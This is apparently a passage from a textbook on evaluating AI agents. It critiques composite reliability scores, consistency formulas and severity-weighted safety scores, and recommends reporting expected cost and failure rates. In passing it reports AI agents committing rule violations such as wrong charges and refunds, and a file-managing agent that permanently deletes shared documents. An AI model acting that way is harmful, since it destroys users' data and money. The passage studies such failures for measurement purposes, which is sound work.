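### Combining several measures into one score

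All the scores so far are averages of successes, but another kind of overall score combines measures of different things. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, drawn from engineering standards in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It measures them with 12 formulas, and the table gives the main ones. In the table, p is the success rate on one task, c is the confidence an agent states after a task, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

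| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool faults, new data formats and rewording | Accuracy after the change / ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − probability of a violation × average severity |

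Consistency also includes how much the agent's actions and costs vary from run to run. The overall score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. They had each model attempt each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

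Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily while the overall reliability score rose only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Models handled broken tools well, but some handled reworded instructions much better than others. Their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA they got no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. The team's blog post, *New Paper*, calls the findings tentative and suggests they may help explain why AI agents have affected the economy only gradually despite excellent benchmark results.

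Overall reliability scores rise slowly partly because of the scale. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent with 16.7% accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.69, and the best agent has 0.87. The weak agent gets 0.92 for robustness because that score compares it only with its own ordinary accuracy. A model that starts near the top of such a scale can't improve much on it, even if it gets much better at the tasks.

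The study also includes no model newer than the GPT-5.5 generation, and consistency has improved since. On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra had a lower average than GPT-5.4 but solved far more tasks in 20 out of 20 runs.

### A perfect consistency score for constant failure

The formula for outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², gives these results for a model with the same success rate on every task:

| Success rate | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
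|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |

The consistency score equals twice the chance that two runs of a task have the same outcome, minus one, so two failures count the same as two successes. A model that always fails therefore gets a perfect score. Raising a model's success rate from 10% to 50% would lower its score to zero, and raising it further to 90% would only bring the score back to where it began.

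Payroll model A scores 0.922 on this measure when the firm weights notes by use. If the model failed every rare case instead of 60% of them, its score would rise to 0.932.

The scores also depend on the number of runs. A task with a true success probability of 0.5 should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and are often lopsided by chance. An earlier version of the formula made some scores too low. Princeton University explains that it gave zero to every task whose runs weren't unanimous, until four readers reported the mistake.

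The tracker's figures show how little this score has to do with being right.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 71.1% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

An agent with 27.6% accuracy has a higher overall reliability score than one with 52.8% accuracy. Similarly, an agent with 16.7% accuracy has better outcome consistency than one with 71.1%. On predictability, an agent that always stated 50% confidence would score 0.75 without providing any information, and nine of the 15 agents scored below that.

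Rabanser and colleagues intend consistency to be separate from accuracy. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Models with the same accuracy can differ in whether users can predict and avoid their failures, like the two earlier models that averaged 0.8. The researchers also give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request in three runs and denies the identical request in two, which is unfair to customers whatever the right answer is. They don't consider consistency desirable everywhere, since someone brainstorming with a model wants varied answers.

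These are good reasons to measure consistency, but not to average it with other scores and leave accuracy out. A buyer who sees only "reliability 0.76" could easily mistake it for a success rate, even though the agent fails on nearly three-quarters of its tasks. Most buyers would find it more useful to see pass@1 and pass^k side by side. Together, these scores also distinguish steady models from erratic ones, and neither gives a model credit for failing every time.

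### Severe failures and shared ones

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement that an agent must meet regardless of its other scores.

Their safety score is still an average over tasks, though, so it has a milder form of the same problem. Low-severity violations have a weight of 0.25 and the most severe have a weight of 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.99, the same as an agent that commits one of the most severe violations in 1% of tasks. In another of their examples, two agents manage files with 80% accuracy, but one sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder and the other sometimes permanently deletes shared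 documents. A buyer needs a separate rate of severe failures to tell such agents apart.

The most recent models break rules less often than earlier ones, but severe violations still occur. Princeton University's *Key Findings* notes that wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violations, and that an agent's scores can differ a lot between the two benchmarks. A language model judged the severity, so its errors could affect these findings.

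The harm from a failure also depends on how many people it affects. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. A tribunal made the airline pay him damages. If a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, the company may owe money to all of them.

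Suppose the payroll firm has 1,000 employees and is choosing between two models that each get 98.1% of a year's notes right. The first makes unrelated errors, so about 19 employees get the wrong pay each week. The second makes no errors for 51 weeks, then miscounts every employee's hours in the one week with a company-wide holiday. Each model makes about 1,000 errors a year, but a clerk who has time to correct 19 payslips a week couldn't correct 1,000 before people's rent is due. Other firms using the second model would have the same problem in the same week, whereas clerks doing the work themselves would probably have made different mistakes at different times.

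This matters even when errors aren't identical. Suppose the correlation between any two employees' errors in the same week is only 0.01. By the formula used earlier for variants of one template, the variance of the weekly number of errors is then about 11 times as large as it would be for unrelated errors (1 + 999 × 0.01 ≈ 11). The average stays at 19, but the standard deviation rises from about 4 to about 14.

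People do at least notice shared failures. A thousand complaints in one week lead quickly to the cause, and correcting one rule in the prompt may fix every later case. Nineteen unrelated errors a week could go unnoticed for years. An evaluator can look for shared failures before the model is in use by sorting the failed test notes by date, branch and type of work. In a random sample of 1,000 notes from the year, the second model would fail on about 19, all from the same week.

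### What to report with a single number

People still need overall scores. The payroll firm can install only one model, so it has to weigh each model's strengths against its weaknesses, and a formula chosen before the test is a safer way to do this than an impression formed afterwards. Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that a long list of results for separate groups makes models hard to compare. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* also describes overall scores as vital for tracking progress, despite its evidence about rankings.

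Overall scores also work fairly well for comparing models of very different ability. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) analyzed the scores of 295 models on 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks were so closely correlated that they carried about as much information as two independent measures. Among the better half of the models, they carried about as much as five. When Wang repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random halves, the halves had different top models 92% of the time. The leading models had nearly equal scores, so the choice between them might matter little to a general user. But the average is a poor guide for a user with a particular task.

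When a firm knows how often each kind of problem arises and what each failure costs, expected cost is the best single number for its decision. Published evaluations rarely have such a specific user, so they should give at least these figures:

- the overall success rate, with its weights and standard error
- the success rate on the weakest stratum, with its standard error
- the expected cost per problem, or the rate of severe failures if the costs are unknown, and the most people that one shared failure could affect
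- the share of planned runs that have no score, and why

Evaluators should add pass^k if users will rely on repeated success at the same task. The payroll firm processes each note once, so it doesn't need pass^k.

Suppose the firm tests models A and C on 400 routine, 300 unusual and 300 rare notes, and scores every run. If the observed rates match the true ones, it can report the following results, with standard errors after the ± signs.

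| Figure | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, weighted by use | 97.6% ± 0.5 | 97.3% ± 0.6 |
| Success rate on rare cases | 40% ± 2.8 | 80% ± 2.3 |
| Expected cost per note (ordinary failure = 1) | 0.318 ± 0.015 | 0.125 ± 0.013 |

The overall success rates differ by 0.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 if the firm ignores the pairing of the notes, so the firm can't tell from them which model is better. The expected costs from the same runs differ by 0.193, with a standard error of about 0.02, so the firm has a clear reason to buy model C.
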